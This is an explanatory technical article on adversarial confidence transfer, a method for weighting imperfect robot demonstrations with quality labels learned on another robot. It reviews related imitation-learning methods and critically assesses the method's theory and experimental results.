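# Adversarial confidence transfer: learning from imperfect robot demonstrations with quality labels from another robot

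## Why do imperfect demonstrations need confidence scores, and where did earlier methods get them?

Adversarial confidence transfer lets a robot learn from recorded demonstrations of mixed quality when nobody has marked which ones are good. It takes quality labels from a second robot or a simulator, where they are easier to get, and transfers the scoring to the robot of interest. Cao, Wang and Sadigh, at Stanford, presented the method at the robotics conference ICRA in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (2022).

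The method belongs to imitation learning, in which a robot acquires a skill from examples of the task. At each time step the robot is in a state $s$ (the angles of its joints, say, and the position of its gripper) and takes an action $a$ (a velocity for the gripper). A policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly a random one, by which it chooses an action in each state. To grade a policy one needs a reward function $R(s,a)$. The expected return is the average total reward that the policy collects, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less:

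$$\eta_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

A demonstration, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt at a task. The learner gets the demonstrations but usually not the rewards, so standard methods assume that every demonstrator was an expert. Cao (2022) explains in the dissertation *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* that this assumption often fails on real robots because people have limited attention and skill, and because an arm with many joints is hard to steer.

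### What goes wrong when a robot copies everything

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each recorded state-action pair as a training example and fits a policy whose actions are as close as possible to the recorded ones. Suppose that in the same state a good demonstration steers right (+1) and a bad one steers left (−1). Cloning with squared error picks the action $a$ that minimises $(a-1)^2+(a+1)^2$, which is 0. The robot then drives straight on, which neither demonstrator did and which may be worse than either turn if there is an obstacle to avoid. Weighting the first term by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 moves the minimum to 0.8, most of the way to the good action.

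Those multipliers are confidence scores, numbers that indicate how useful each state-action pair is to imitate. In much of machine learning, "confidence" instead means the learner's certainty about its own output. Reweighting makes pairs with higher confidence count more in the training loss.

Most of the methods below reweight a different learner, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016. GAIL trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator $D$, which receives a state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high for pairs that the policy produced and low for pairs from the demonstrations:

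$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{demo}}}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Here $x$ is a state-action pair, and $p_\pi$ and $p_{\text{demo}}$ are the distributions of these pairs under the policy and in the demonstrations. The policy receives $-\log D(x)$ as its reward, so the reward is highest where the discriminator misclassifies the policy's behaviour as a demonstration. Ideally, training ends when the two distributions match. GAIL would therefore not average the two steering actions, as a learner trained with squared error does, but would go right half the time and left half the time. The robot would still hit the obstacle in half of its runs, because both learners copy the bad share of the data.

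Someone has to find the bad recordings before they can be thrown away, and Cao considers the case where too few expert demonstrations remain afterwards. A clumsy attempt may still contain a good approach to the object before it goes wrong, and a graded score on each pair makes it possible to keep that part.

### Scores from a labeller

The most direct way to get confidence scores is to have a person rate the target robot's demonstrations. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) built two methods on such ratings in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*. They argue that rating a demonstration is easier than giving one, just as a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it.

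They define confidence exactly, as the probability $r(x)$ that a pair $x$ came from the optimal policy and not from one of the worse policies in the mixture. If $p(x)$ is the frequency of the pair in the whole set and $\alpha$ the share of optimal data, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{\text{opt}}(x)=\frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}$$

So weighting every pair by $r(x)/\alpha$ turns an average over the mixed set into an average over only the optimal demonstrations, and GAIL with those weights is trained to imitate the optimal policy. This justification for reweighting depends on $r(x)$ being a correct probability.

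Only part of the data needs confidence scores. Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) first trains a classifier on the labelled and unlabelled pairs together to predict the missing scores, then runs GAIL with the demonstrations weighted by their scores. IC-GAIL skips the classifier, so classifier errors cannot accumulate in a later step. It mixes the robot's own behaviour with the non-optimal part of the data and trains until the mixture matches the full demonstration set. The robot's policy must then be optimal.

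For each simulated task, Wu and colleagues drew equal numbers of pairs from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones, and attached scores to 20% of them. The scores came from a classifier trained beforehand on the demonstrations, not from human raters. Both methods beat plain GAIL on the same data by a wide margin, though the margin was smaller on a walking task. To imitate human error, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the scores on one task and found that it did little harm. Real raters' errors probably don't cancel out as random noise does, because a cautious person may score everything too low and an optimist everything too high.

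### Scores from the return

If the total reward of each demonstration is known, it can be used to score the demonstration without anyone rating individual actions. Cao and Sadigh (2021) did this in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, and combined the result with a second score for whether the target robot could physically perform the motion.

The raw return is a bad confidence score. Cao gives the example of a car that earns a reward for reaching a goal and a small penalty for every step. If the goal is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1, a car that drives perfectly earns 9 when it starts one step away but only 2 when it starts eight steps away. A car that starts one step away and wanders for five steps earns 5, so the raw return ranks its poor driving above the perfect eight-step drive. A learner that weighted demonstrations this way would see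 few good examples of how to approach the goal from far away.

The correction compares each demonstration with the best one from about the same place. Let $\eta_\xi$ be the return of demonstration $\xi$ and $f(s_0)$ the highest return among demonstrations that start within a small distance of its starting state $s_0$. The confidence is then

$$w(\xi)=\exp\left(-\frac{(\eta_\xi-f(s_0))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

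where $\sigma$ sets how fast confidence falls with the shortfall. Both perfect drives now score 1. The wanderer falls 4 points short of its neighbour and, with $\sigma=2$, scores about 0.14.

Every pair in a demonstration gets the same score, so a good move inside a failed attempt gets little weight. Cao replies that important moves recur in the high-scoring demonstrations and gain weight by repetition, which seems right as long as there are enough of those demonstrations. A less obvious weakness is that if only one demonstration starts in some region, the formula treats it as its own best neighbour and gives it a score of 1, however bad it was. The method also needs the return of every demonstration, and many real tasks have no well-defined reward function from which to compute it.

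### Rankings, and why added noise can invert them

Ranking two attempts is often easier than scoring them. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) starts from demonstrations that a person has ordered from worst to best. As *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes, the method trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that better demonstrations have a higher total reward than worse ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximizes this reward. The policy can surpass every demonstration because the reward function extrapolates beyond them.

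Some theory supports the hope that a few comparisons suffice. Brown and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison halves the set of candidate reward functions on average, so about seven comparisons remove 99% of the ambiguity. It is much harder to train a neural network that must give sensible rewards for states it has hardly seen.

D-REX needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, runs that policy with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions, and labels the noisier runs as worse. This assumes that the demonstrations are better than a purely random policy and that more noise means worse performance.

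D-REX's ranking can fail when many of the demonstrations are failures. If an arm moves steadily into a wall in most of its recordings, the cloned policy hits the wall nearly every time. Added noise sometimes makes it miss, so the noisier runs are better, but D-REX labels them as worse. The learned reward then favours the collision. The effect is milder when the demonstrations are nearly random, because noise then changes little and the ranking is arbitrary. Cao and colleagues don't use self-generated rankings because their demonstration sets may contain such attempts.

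### Learning the scores from a few rankings

Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL) combines the two approaches by learning confidence weights from a small number of ranked demonstrations. Zhang, Cao, Sadigh and colleagues at Tsinghua and Stanford presented it in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021). Like the 2022 transfer paper, the CAIL paper acknowledges grant RFP2-000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

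CAIL has two losses. The inner loss $L_{\text{in}}$ is an ordinary imitation loss in which each state-action pair has a weight $\beta$. The implementation uses the loss from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL whose discriminator also yields an estimate of the reward. The outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ measures how much that estimate disagrees with the rankings. It sums the estimated reward along each ranked demonstration and, for each pair in the wrong order, adds a penalty equal to the gap between their totals.

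The difficulty is that the outer loss depends on the learner's parameters $\theta$ and not directly on the weights. The weights matter only through what the learner would become if it trained on them. CAIL handles this with a trial update, and each round has three steps:

1. Take a trial step on the imitation loss with the current weights, $\theta'=\theta-\mu\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta,\beta)$, without keeping the result.
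2. Change the weights in the direction that would have made the trial learner rank better, $\beta\leftarrow\beta-\alpha\nabla_\beta L_{\text{out}}(\theta')$.
3. Go back to the original $\theta$ and take a real step with the new weights.

Here $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes. If the inner loss is a weighted sum of losses $\ell_i$, one for each pair, and we ignore normalisation, the chain rule gives $-\mu\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$ as the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the weight of pair $i$. A pair therefore gains weight when changing $\theta$ to imitate it more closely also improves the ranking of the demonstrations.

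Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure never raises the outer loss if that loss is smooth, the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions at every step, and $\mu$ is small enough. They also prove that if, in addition, the gradients are bounded and the step sizes shrink with the number of steps $T$ ($\alpha$ as $1/\sqrt{T}$, $\mu$ as $1/T$), the smallest expected squared gradient with respect to the weights during training is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

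The paper's introduction describes this as convergence to the optimal confidence, but the theorems prove something weaker, so the case for CAIL has to rest on the experiments. A vanishing gradient identifies the best weights only if the outer loss is convex in them. The proof also satisfies the condition on directions by leaving $\theta$ unchanged whenever the condition fails, so the procedure may stall. The rate is less informative than it looks, because an intermediate step of the proof bounds the gradient with respect to the weights by a constant times $\mu$. Since $\mu$ shrinks as $1/T$, that gradient goes to zero whether or not the weights are any good.

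CAIL performed fairly well with few ranked demonstrations. Each task had 200 demonstrations, ranging from near-optimal attempts to outright failures, and only ten were ranked. On Reacher, where a simulated two-link arm must touch a target, Cao reports an average return of −7.82 for CAIL and −23.06 for 2IWIL. The best-performing policy, used as the oracle, reached −4.31. When a real UR5e arm had to carry a bottle around an obstacle, CAIL succeeded in 100% of 100 trials and 2IWIL in 83%, while T-REX and D-REX never succeeded. On Reacher, CAIL scored −8.0 with only two of the 200 demonstrations ranked and −7.8 with all of them ranked, so nearly all the benefit came from the first comparison.

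The comparison with 2IWIL somewhat favours CAIL. 2IWIL needs real confidence values, but Zhang and colleagues gave it evenly spaced numbers derived from the rankings. This is reasonable when only rankings are available, but it leaves open how the two methods would compare if 2IWIL had real confidence values. CAIL's lead over 2IWIL was also not statistically significant on the walking robot Ant ($p=0.14$) or the simulated arm ($p=0.10$). On Reacher and the real arm, the gaps are large relative to the spread between runs.

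### The labels that remain

Later work has refined the use of confidence but still needs labels. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a poor action can outweigh a better one if it occurs more often. Suppose a poor action has confidence 0.2 and a good action in the same state has confidence 0.8, but the poor one occurs five times as often. The poor action then has a total weight of 1.0, against 0.8 for the good one. In the steering example, the cloned action would be about −0.11, slightly on the wrong side.

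By the Bayes argument above, this should not be a problem, because if 0.2 really is the probability that the common action came from the optimal policy, then the optimal policy does take it more often. The objection applies when the scores measure quality instead, as they often do in practice. In one of their tests, for example, Liu and colleagues computed confidence from normalised rewards. To fix the problem, they count each demonstrated pair twice when training the discriminator, as a good example with weight $r$ and as a bad one with weight $1-r$. The reward for imitating a pair then cannot exceed $-\log(1-r)$, however common the pair is, whereas 2IWIL has no such limit. The limit is 0.22 for the poor action and 1.61 for the good one.

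PN-GAIL's standard set-up still uses confidence labels on 20% of the target demonstrations. Performance fell only a little when Liu and colleagues reduced this share, to as low as 1% on Ant, but they always kept some labels. They also retested the ranking methods on an Ant data set with ten poor demonstrations for every optimal one. PN-GAIL averaged a return of 2960 and CAIL 2337, while T-REX and D-REX both scored below −1800. A second group thus found the same order among the older methods, although it ran them using CAIL's published code.

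Some methods need no labels but rely on assumptions about the mix of demonstrations. WGAIL, from 2021, infers confidence from the policy and the discriminator during training, but according to Liu and colleagues it needs a high proportion of optimal demonstrations. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) reports that the estimated confidence tends to drift towards suboptimal behaviour when that behaviour makes up most of the set. This is hard to avoid because, without outside information, the most common behaviour in a data set looks like the intended one.

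Cao and colleagues address the case in which the target robot's demonstrations come with no scores, returns or rankings, and may be mostly bad. They argue that labels for a complex task would have to cover the whole range of states and actions, which takes a great deal of work, and that crowdsourced labels are noisy. The quality information therefore has to come from another robot whose demonstrations already have scores. None of the earlier methods can use those scores directly. The return-based method of 2021 could use demonstrations from a different robot, but only if both robots describe their states in the same way. A reward function that T-REX learns on one robot takes that robot's states as input, but states can differ between robots. An arm with seven joints and an arm with five describe their states with lists of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the third number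 may describe something different on each robot.

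## How does the method carry confidence from one robot to another?

Cao and colleagues translate each robot's state-action pairs into a common set of features and score those features instead of comparing the two robots' states directly.

The method starts from two sets of demonstrations. The source set $\Xi^{\text{src}}$ comes from one robot or simulator (the source environment), and every state-action pair in it is labelled with a confidence $c^{\text{src}}(s,a)$. The target set $\Xi^{\text{tar}}$ comes from the robot that needs a policy (the target environment) and has no confidence labels. Demonstrations in either set may range from optimal to harmful.

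For the experiments, Cao made the source labels from returns. The demonstration with the lowest return got 0, the one with the highest got 1, and every pair in a demonstration got that demonstration's score. These labels lack the correction for starting position that Cao and Sadigh introduced a year earlier. The rest of the method does not depend on how the source labels are made.

### What the two robots must have in common

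A score can only carry over if the robots' situations are comparable in some way. Cao and colleagues call this correspondence and define it with three objects. The relation $\Phi$ is a set of pairs $(s^{\text{src}},s^{\text{tar}})$ of source and target states that count as related. The map $H_1$ takes a source state and action and returns a target action, and $H_2$ does the reverse. Let $p^{\text{src}}(s,a)$ and $p^{\text{tar}}(s,a)$ be the states that follow when each robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $(s^{\text{src}},s^{\text{tar}})\in\Phi$, then for every source action $a$ and every target action $b$ it must hold that

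$$\big(p^{\text{src}}(s^{\text{src}},a),\;p^{\text{tar}}(s^{\text{tar}},H_1(s^{\text{src}},a))\big)\in\Phi$$

$$\big(p^{\text{src}}(s^{\text{src}},H_2(s^{\text{tar}},b)),\;p^{\text{tar}}(s^{\text{tar}},b)\big)\in\Phi$$

When the two robots are in related states, any move by one has a matching move for the other, and the two moves lead to related states again.

In the paper's example, a three-joint arm and a seven-joint arm both reach for the centre of a bowl without hitting obstacles. A natural $\Phi$ relates two postures if they put the gripper in the same place relative to the bowl. When the three-joint arm moves its gripper one centimetre towards the bowl, $H_1$ gives the command that moves the seven-joint arm's gripper the same distance in the same direction. This works if actions are gripper movements, as in the paper's experiments with arms of different joint counts, but it fails if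 actions are joint velocities. A seven-joint arm can hold its gripper at one point in many postures, and the joint velocities needed for the next centimetre depend on the posture, which $H_1$ does not receive as an input.

Taken literally, the definition holds for any two robots, because it is satisfied by a relation that pairs every source state with every target state. Whatever the robots do next, they end up in related states. The method needs related state-action pairs to deserve about the same confidence, but the definition doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't involve confidence or reward.

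An earlier definition, from *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to what confidence transfer needs. It allows a map between two environments only if every state-action pair that the map sends to an optimal pair is itself optimal. It requires the dynamics to agree only where behaviour is optimal, whereas Cao and colleagues require agreement for every possible action. Confidence transfer would need a graded version of this definition, since it also has to tell mediocre behaviour from bad.

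### The three stages

Cao and colleagues consider it harder than necessary to use correspondence to translate every source state and action into the target robot's terms. A translator from the three-joint arm to the seven-joint arm would have to produce seven plausible joint angles from three. A scorer may need only the gripper's distance from the obstacle and whether the gripper is moving closer.

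They therefore use a latent space $\mathcal{Z}$, a space of feature vectors that both robots share. The source encoder $E^{\text{src}}$ and the target encoder $E^{\text{tar}}$ are neural networks that turn each robot's state-action pairs into vectors in $\mathcal{Z}$. A shared decoder $F$ turns each vector into a confidence score. For the robot arms, Cao used three layers for each encoder and one for $F$, so most of the processing happens in the encoders.

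The first stage uses only source data. It trains $E^{\text{src}}$ and $F$ together to reproduce the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\Xi^{\text{src}}}\Big[\big\|F(E^{\text{src}}(s,a))-c^{\text{src}}(s,a)\big\|\Big]$$

Both networks are then frozen. If both encoders could still change, they could match each other perfectly by mapping every input to the same point, which would make the features useless. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes this degenerate case. With the source encoder frozen, the source features keep the information about confidence, and the target encoder has to match their whole distribution.

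The second stage trains $E^{\text{tar}}$ to do this. No one has told the learner which target pair belongs with which source pair, so it can only compare the two sets of features as distributions. The comparison works like GAIL's, with the target encoder in the place of the policy. A discriminator $D_k$ receives the features of $k$ consecutive state-action pairs (a partial trajectory), joined into one long vector $z_{1:k}$, and estimates the probability that they came from the source:

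$$\mathcal{L}^k_{\text{fea}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[\log D_k(z_{1:k})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{tar}}\big[\log(1-D_k(z_{1:k}))\big]$$

A second discriminator $D'_k$ does the same with the $k$ confidence scores that $F$ computes from those features:

$$\mathcal{L}^k_{\text{con}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[\log D'_k(F(z_1),\dots,F(z_k))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{tar}}\big[\log(1-D'_k(F(z_1),\dots,F(z_k)))\big]$$

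If each feature vector has ten numbers, $D_3$ receives thirty numbers and $D'_3$ receives three. There is one discriminator of each kind for every length from 1 to $K$. The discriminators minimise their losses, while the target encoder maximises the weighted sum

$$\max_{E^{\text{tar}}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathcal{L}^k_{\text{fea}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^k_{\text{con}}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the confidence scores. When source and target features have the same distribution, the best a discriminator can do is to answer ½ every time. Its loss is then $2\log 2\approx1.39$, the most that the encoder can force on an ideal discriminator.

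The pseudocode in the appendix of Cao's dissertation repeats three steps until training converges:

1. For each $k$ from 1 to $K$, draw a batch of partial trajectories of length $k$.
2. Update the target encoder on all lengths together.
3. For each $k$, update $D_k$ and $D'_k$.

Neither the paper nor the dissertation gives the values of $K$ and $\lambda$. This matters more than in ordinary supervised learning, where one can try several values and keep those that do best on held-out labels. The target robot has no labels, so the obvious way to compare settings is to train a policy with each and measure how well the robot performs.

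In the third stage, the target encoder and the frozen decoder give each target state-action pair the score $F(E^{\text{tar}}(s,a))$, and the imitation learner, which was behaviour cloning for the arms, uses the scores as weights. The policy trains on the target robot's own states and actions and never uses the latent space, so a badly trained encoder can give a demonstration the wrong weight but can't produce a movement that the robot is unable to make. A method that translates actions from another robot could produce such a movement.

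### Why the method matches sequences

Cao and colleagues use the example of two robots making a burger to explain why the method uses partial trajectories. The bottom bun always comes before the patty, lettuce and tomato. If the discriminator sees only one step at a time, the encoder may match one robot placing the bottom bun with the other placing the lettuce or even the top bun.

A smaller example shows exactly what goes wrong. Suppose that every source demonstration has two steps, $A$ and then $B$, with confidences 0.9 and 0.2. Every target demonstration also has two steps, $x$ and then $y$, and the correct match is $x$ with $A$ and $y$ with $B$. The target encoder could find this match or the reverse:

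| | $x\to A,\;y\to B$ | $x\to B,\;y\to A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single features, target | half $A$, half $B$ | half $A$, half $B$ |
| Single features, source | half $A$, half $B$ | half $A$, half $B$ |
| Feature pairs, target | always $(A,B)$ | always $(B,A)$ |
| Feature pairs, source | always $(A,B)$ | always $(A,B)$ |

With $K=1$, both encoders get a perfect result, although the reversed one gives the good step a confidence of 0.2 and the bad step 0.9. The confidence discriminator $D'_1$ can't distinguish the encoders either, since half the scores are 0.9 and half are 0.2 in both cases. With $K=2$, the reversed encoder produces the sequence $(B,A)$, which never occurs in the source, so $D_2$ can identify it every time and only the correct encoder still gets a perfect result.

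Methods that translate between robots have the same ambiguity. *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) explains that one translator can map each state to the other robot's next state and a second can map it back, which still meets the usual requirement that a round trip return to its starting point. The paper therefore adds a learned model of how the second robot moves, to check that translated actions lead to the right translated states. Partial trajectories constrain the match less, but they require only the recorded demonstrations.

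Longer sequences help only if the order of steps is distinctive. If both robots cycle through two phases, as in walking, the source contains $A,B,A,B,\dots$ and the sequences $(A,B)$ and $(B,A)$ are about equally common. The reversed encoder's output is then half a cycle out of step, and the discriminators can detect almost no difference until $K$ approaches the length of a whole demonstration.

### What the confidence-level loss adds

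Cao and colleagues add $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ because the feature loss ignores confidence, so it might still match pairs with different confidence values. But a perfect feature match already implies a perfect confidence match, because $F$ is frozen and shared by both robots. If the source and target features have the same distribution, so do the scores that $F$ computes from them, and the same holds for sequences of any length. The extra loss therefore can't distinguish a correct perfect feature match from an incorrect one, as the reversed encoder with $K=1$ illustrates.

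The confidence discriminator can help while the feature match is imperfect, which in practice is probably always. Suppose that features have two components and that $F$ simply returns the first. An encoder error of 0.3 in the first component shifts every score by 0.3, while the same error in the second has no effect on the scores. The feature discriminator may penalise both errors equally, but the confidence discriminator detects only the error in the first component, so the loss term weighted by $\lambda$ pushes the remaining error towards components that $F$ ignores. This is more relevant on the arms, where the single-layer decoder uses only one direction in the latent space (a weighted sum of the components). The feature discriminators compare all directions, including those that the first stage of training had no reason to make meaningful.

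An earlier paper that Cao co-wrote, *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017), gives some reason to doubt this use of separate discriminators. The paper covers image classifiers, whose features tend to form one cluster per class. Adversarial training can match the wrong clusters, and Long and colleagues argue that using one discriminator for features and another for predictions does not prevent such mismatches, because neither captures how features and predictions vary together. They instead gave a single discriminator the products of features and predictions, and improved on the best earlier results on five image data sets.

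The same change might help here, but it would not remove the ambiguity in principle. The score is a function of the features, so it adds no information for an ideal discriminator that already receives them. Any gain would come from making differences easier for a real, limited network to detect.

### The same procedure in image recognition

Training an encoder on labelled data, freezing it, and then fitting a second encoder to it was already known in domain adaptation, the study of how to apply a model trained on one kind of data to another kind that has no labels. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (ADDA), by Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), proposed this procedure for images. ADDA trains an encoder and a classifier on labelled source images, freezes the encoder, and trains a target encoder until a discriminator can't distinguish its features from the source features. The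 source classifier then labels the target images. Replacing the classifier with a confidence decoder gives the method of Cao and colleagues with $K=1$ and $\lambda=0$, apart from two details of training.

Tzeng and colleagues start ADDA's target encoder as a copy of the source encoder, because an encoder with no labels and no shared weights may quickly settle on a degenerate solution. With a copy, a handwritten 7 starts near the printed 7s, and training only has to move it a little. Two robots with state vectors of different lengths can't share a full copy, since the first layer would not fit. Cao's pseudocode just initialises all the networks, so the target encoder may start as close to a wrong match as to the right one.

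ADDA's results suggest that the starting point matters, because adaptation seems to improve a rough match much more readily than it creates one. When Tzeng and colleagues adapted a classifier from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 76.0%. On a harder task, from colour images of household objects to depth images, accuracy rose from 13.9% to 21.1%. But in three object classes the classifier labelled no target images correctly before adaptation, and adaptation did not fix this. In the robot method, the partial trajectories have to provide the guidance that ADDA gets from the copied weights.

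The second detail is the encoder's loss. As written in the paper, the target encoder maximises the discriminator's loss. Tzeng and colleagues warn that this can stall early in training, when the discriminator quickly becomes accurate. Suppose $D$ gives a target feature only a 0.01 probability of coming from the source. The gradient of $-\log(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's output before its final sigmoid (the function that turns a number into a probability) is $D$, or 0.01. ADDA instead minimises $-\log D$, for which the gradient has size $1-D$, or 0.99. Both losses move the encoder in the same direction, but ADDA's gradient is 99 times as large in this example.

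Some newer methods for sharing data between robots avoid the ambiguity by using paired examples. *Latent Action Diffusion for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation* (2025) describes encoders for different robot hands and grippers that learn from matched actions, with a contrastive loss that draws matched examples together in the latent space and keeps others apart. *UniLatent* (2026) keeps the frozen encoder but drops the discriminator. It trains on about 100,000 pairs of simulated images in which two different arms hold their grippers in the same pose, and the source encoder learns by regression to give each image the features of its partner. When $x$ is paired with $A$ in the training data, the reversed match can't arise. Producing the simulated pairs requires a simulator with accurate models of both robots, which Cao and colleagues don't need. Both newer methods also transfer the policy rather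 than a judgement of quality.

### Running earlier methods in the shared space

Cao and colleagues argue that the latent space is useful beyond their own algorithm. They suggest that earlier methods that required both robots to share a state space could run on the latent features instead. For example, T-REX could learn a reward function from ranked source demonstrations processed by the source encoder, then apply it to the target robot through the target encoder.

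They don't test this, and it seems more plausible for some methods than for others. The source encoder is trained only to predict confidence, so nothing in its training preserves other information. Its features may be enough for learning a reward function, which also measures quality, although T-REX would then learn from rankings in a space that already required full confidence labels to build. They are less likely to be enough for the 2021 method of Cao and Sadigh, which also has to estimate whether the target robot can physically follow a motion. Two motions that are equally good for the source robot may have nearly identical features even if the target robot can perform only one of them.

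## What did the experiments find, and how strong is the evidence?

Cao and colleagues tested the method on four pairs of robots, using demonstrations that were mostly bad.

| Test | Source → target | Task | Demonstrations per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 1-joint → 2-joint simulated arm | Touch a red point | 94 random, 5 half-trained, 1 optimal |
| Ant | 4-legged → 5-legged simulated walker | Move right as fast as possible | 48 random, 49 at 25%, 97 at 50%, 5 at 75%, 1 optimal |
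| Simulated arm, OT | 7-joint → 5-joint Panda arm | Reach the centre of a plate without hitting the walls | 10 optimal, 200 out of time |
| Simulated arm, OSC | As in OT | As in OT | 40 optimal, 80 off-centre, 150 collisions |
| Real arm | Simulated → physical Panda arm, both with 7 joints | Put a cube on a shelf | 15 placements, 20 collisions |

The percentages for Ant show where a partly trained policy's return falls on a scale from a random policy's return (0%) to an optimal policy's (100%). Reacher's half-trained policy is at 50% on the same kind of scale.

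The simulated arm is tested in an easy and a hard setting. In the easy one, OT (optimal and out-of-time), the state includes the gripper's position, which means the same thing on both arms. In the hard one, OSC (optimal, suboptimal and collision), the state consists of joint positions, velocities and torques, which are much harder to match between a seven-joint arm and a five-joint one.

For the last test, people steered the simulated arm with a mouse and moved the physical arm by hand. They recorded five placements each on the left, middle and right of the shelf, five collisions with each of three shelf boundaries, and five collisions with a stack of books.

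### What the source labels reward

The source labels are returns scaled from 0 to 1, and they separate failures from successes better than they separate good successes from poor ones. According to Cao, the simulated arm loses 1,000 points for a collision or for running out of time, and earns up to 400 for landing on the plate, with the most at the centre. It also loses points at each step for its distance from the centre. If this distance penalty is about the same for all demonstrations, a landing at the edge of the plate still scores at least 1000/1400, or 0.71. The 80 off-centre demonstrations in OSC then have a total weight of at least 57, against 40 for the 40 optimal ones. A learner with perfectly accurate labels of this kind would still copy a good deal of off-centre reaching.

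The labels for the shelf task may be worse. A placement scores 300 points in the middle, 200 on the left and 100 on the right, and each time step subtracts 1. Since the average demonstration lasts about 300 steps, a typical placement on the right returns about −200. Cao and colleagues list no penalty for collisions, so a demonstration that ended in a collision after 150 steps would return −150 and get a higher confidence than the successful placement.

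### The methods in the comparison

GAIL, the baseline, gives all the target demonstrations equal weight. The oracle weights them by their true confidence, so it shows how well the imitation learner could perform if the transfer were perfect.

The main competitor is Dynamics Cycle-Consistency (DCC), the method of Zhang and colleagues that translates between robots and checks the translations with a learned model $T$ of how the second robot moves. If $G$ translates states and $H$ translates actions, then translating and then moving should give the same result as moving and then translating:

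$$\big\|G(s_{t+1})-T\big(G(s_t),H(s_t,a_t)\big)\big\|\approx 0$$

DCC was designed to transfer policies. In one of the original tests, a policy that scored 6,270 on a two-legged running robot scored 2,471 after translation to a three-legged one, while a translator without the dynamics requirement scored −43. As a baseline here, DCC presumably translates each pair from the target robot into the source robot's terms and scores it there. Zhang and colleagues usually trained it on 50,000 random trajectories from each robot. Cao and colleagues trained it on the demonstrations and some random trajectories, but they don't say how many, so it's hard to know whether DCC had enough data to work well.

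The paper tests two reduced versions of the new method, called ablations, to find out what each component contributes. In the paper's main text, Ours-Feature matches only the features of single state-action pairs, and Ours-Confidence also matches confidence scores. The full method adds partial trajectories.

### The results

Cao reports means and standard deviations over ten runs. Each evaluation used 100 attempts (rollouts) for Reacher and Ant and 500 for the arms. The last two rows show what share of the gap between GAIL and the oracle each method closes, calculated from the means.

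| | Reacher, return | Ant, return | OT, success (%) | OSC, success (%) | OT, return | OSC, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −47.13±5.67 | 507.85±338.80 | 42.8±11.9 | 21.2±8.6 | −902.2±152.2 | −1065.8±105.8 |
| DCC | −41.11±5.35 | 1218.59±231.74 | 76.4±3.4 | 49.5±15.2 | −495.6±46.5 | −723.7±121.4 |
| Ours-Feature | −43.97±4.68 | 1059.02±280.95 | 31.2±7.5 | 37.6±18.3 | −1198.4±80.4 | −868.1±265.7 |
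| Ours-Confidence | −41.82±6.80 | 1263.04±343.02 | 59.6±0.8 | 42.0±11.9 | −781.9±12.7 | −821.2±121.4 |
| Full method | −39.53±4.32 | 1556.43±159.12 | 92.8±1.0 | 52.4±7.9 | −154.8±12.8 | −702.2±104.4 |
| Oracle | −28.73±3.97 | 1622.55±179.43 | 100.0±0.0 | 59.6±13.2 | −55.6±2.3 | −613.9±159.4 |
| *Gap closed by DCC* | 33% | 64% | 59% | 74% | 48% | 76% |
| *Gap closed by full method* | 41% | 94% | 87% | 81% | 88% | 80% |

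The full method has the best mean after the oracle on every task, and it beats GAIL by a large margin on all of them except Reacher. Confidence from one robot can evidently help another learn. The advantage over DCC is less clear, because the full method leads by a wide margin on Ant and OT but by only 1.6 points of return on Reacher and 2.9 percentage points of success on OSC.

Cao and colleagues describe the method as comparable with the oracle on both Reacher and Ant. This is fair for Ant, where the difference is well within the spread between runs. On Reacher, however, the method is 10.8 points below the oracle, more than twice the standard deviation of either, and it closes less than half of the gap. Its lead over DCC on Reacher is also not statistically significant in the paper's test ($p=0.147$).

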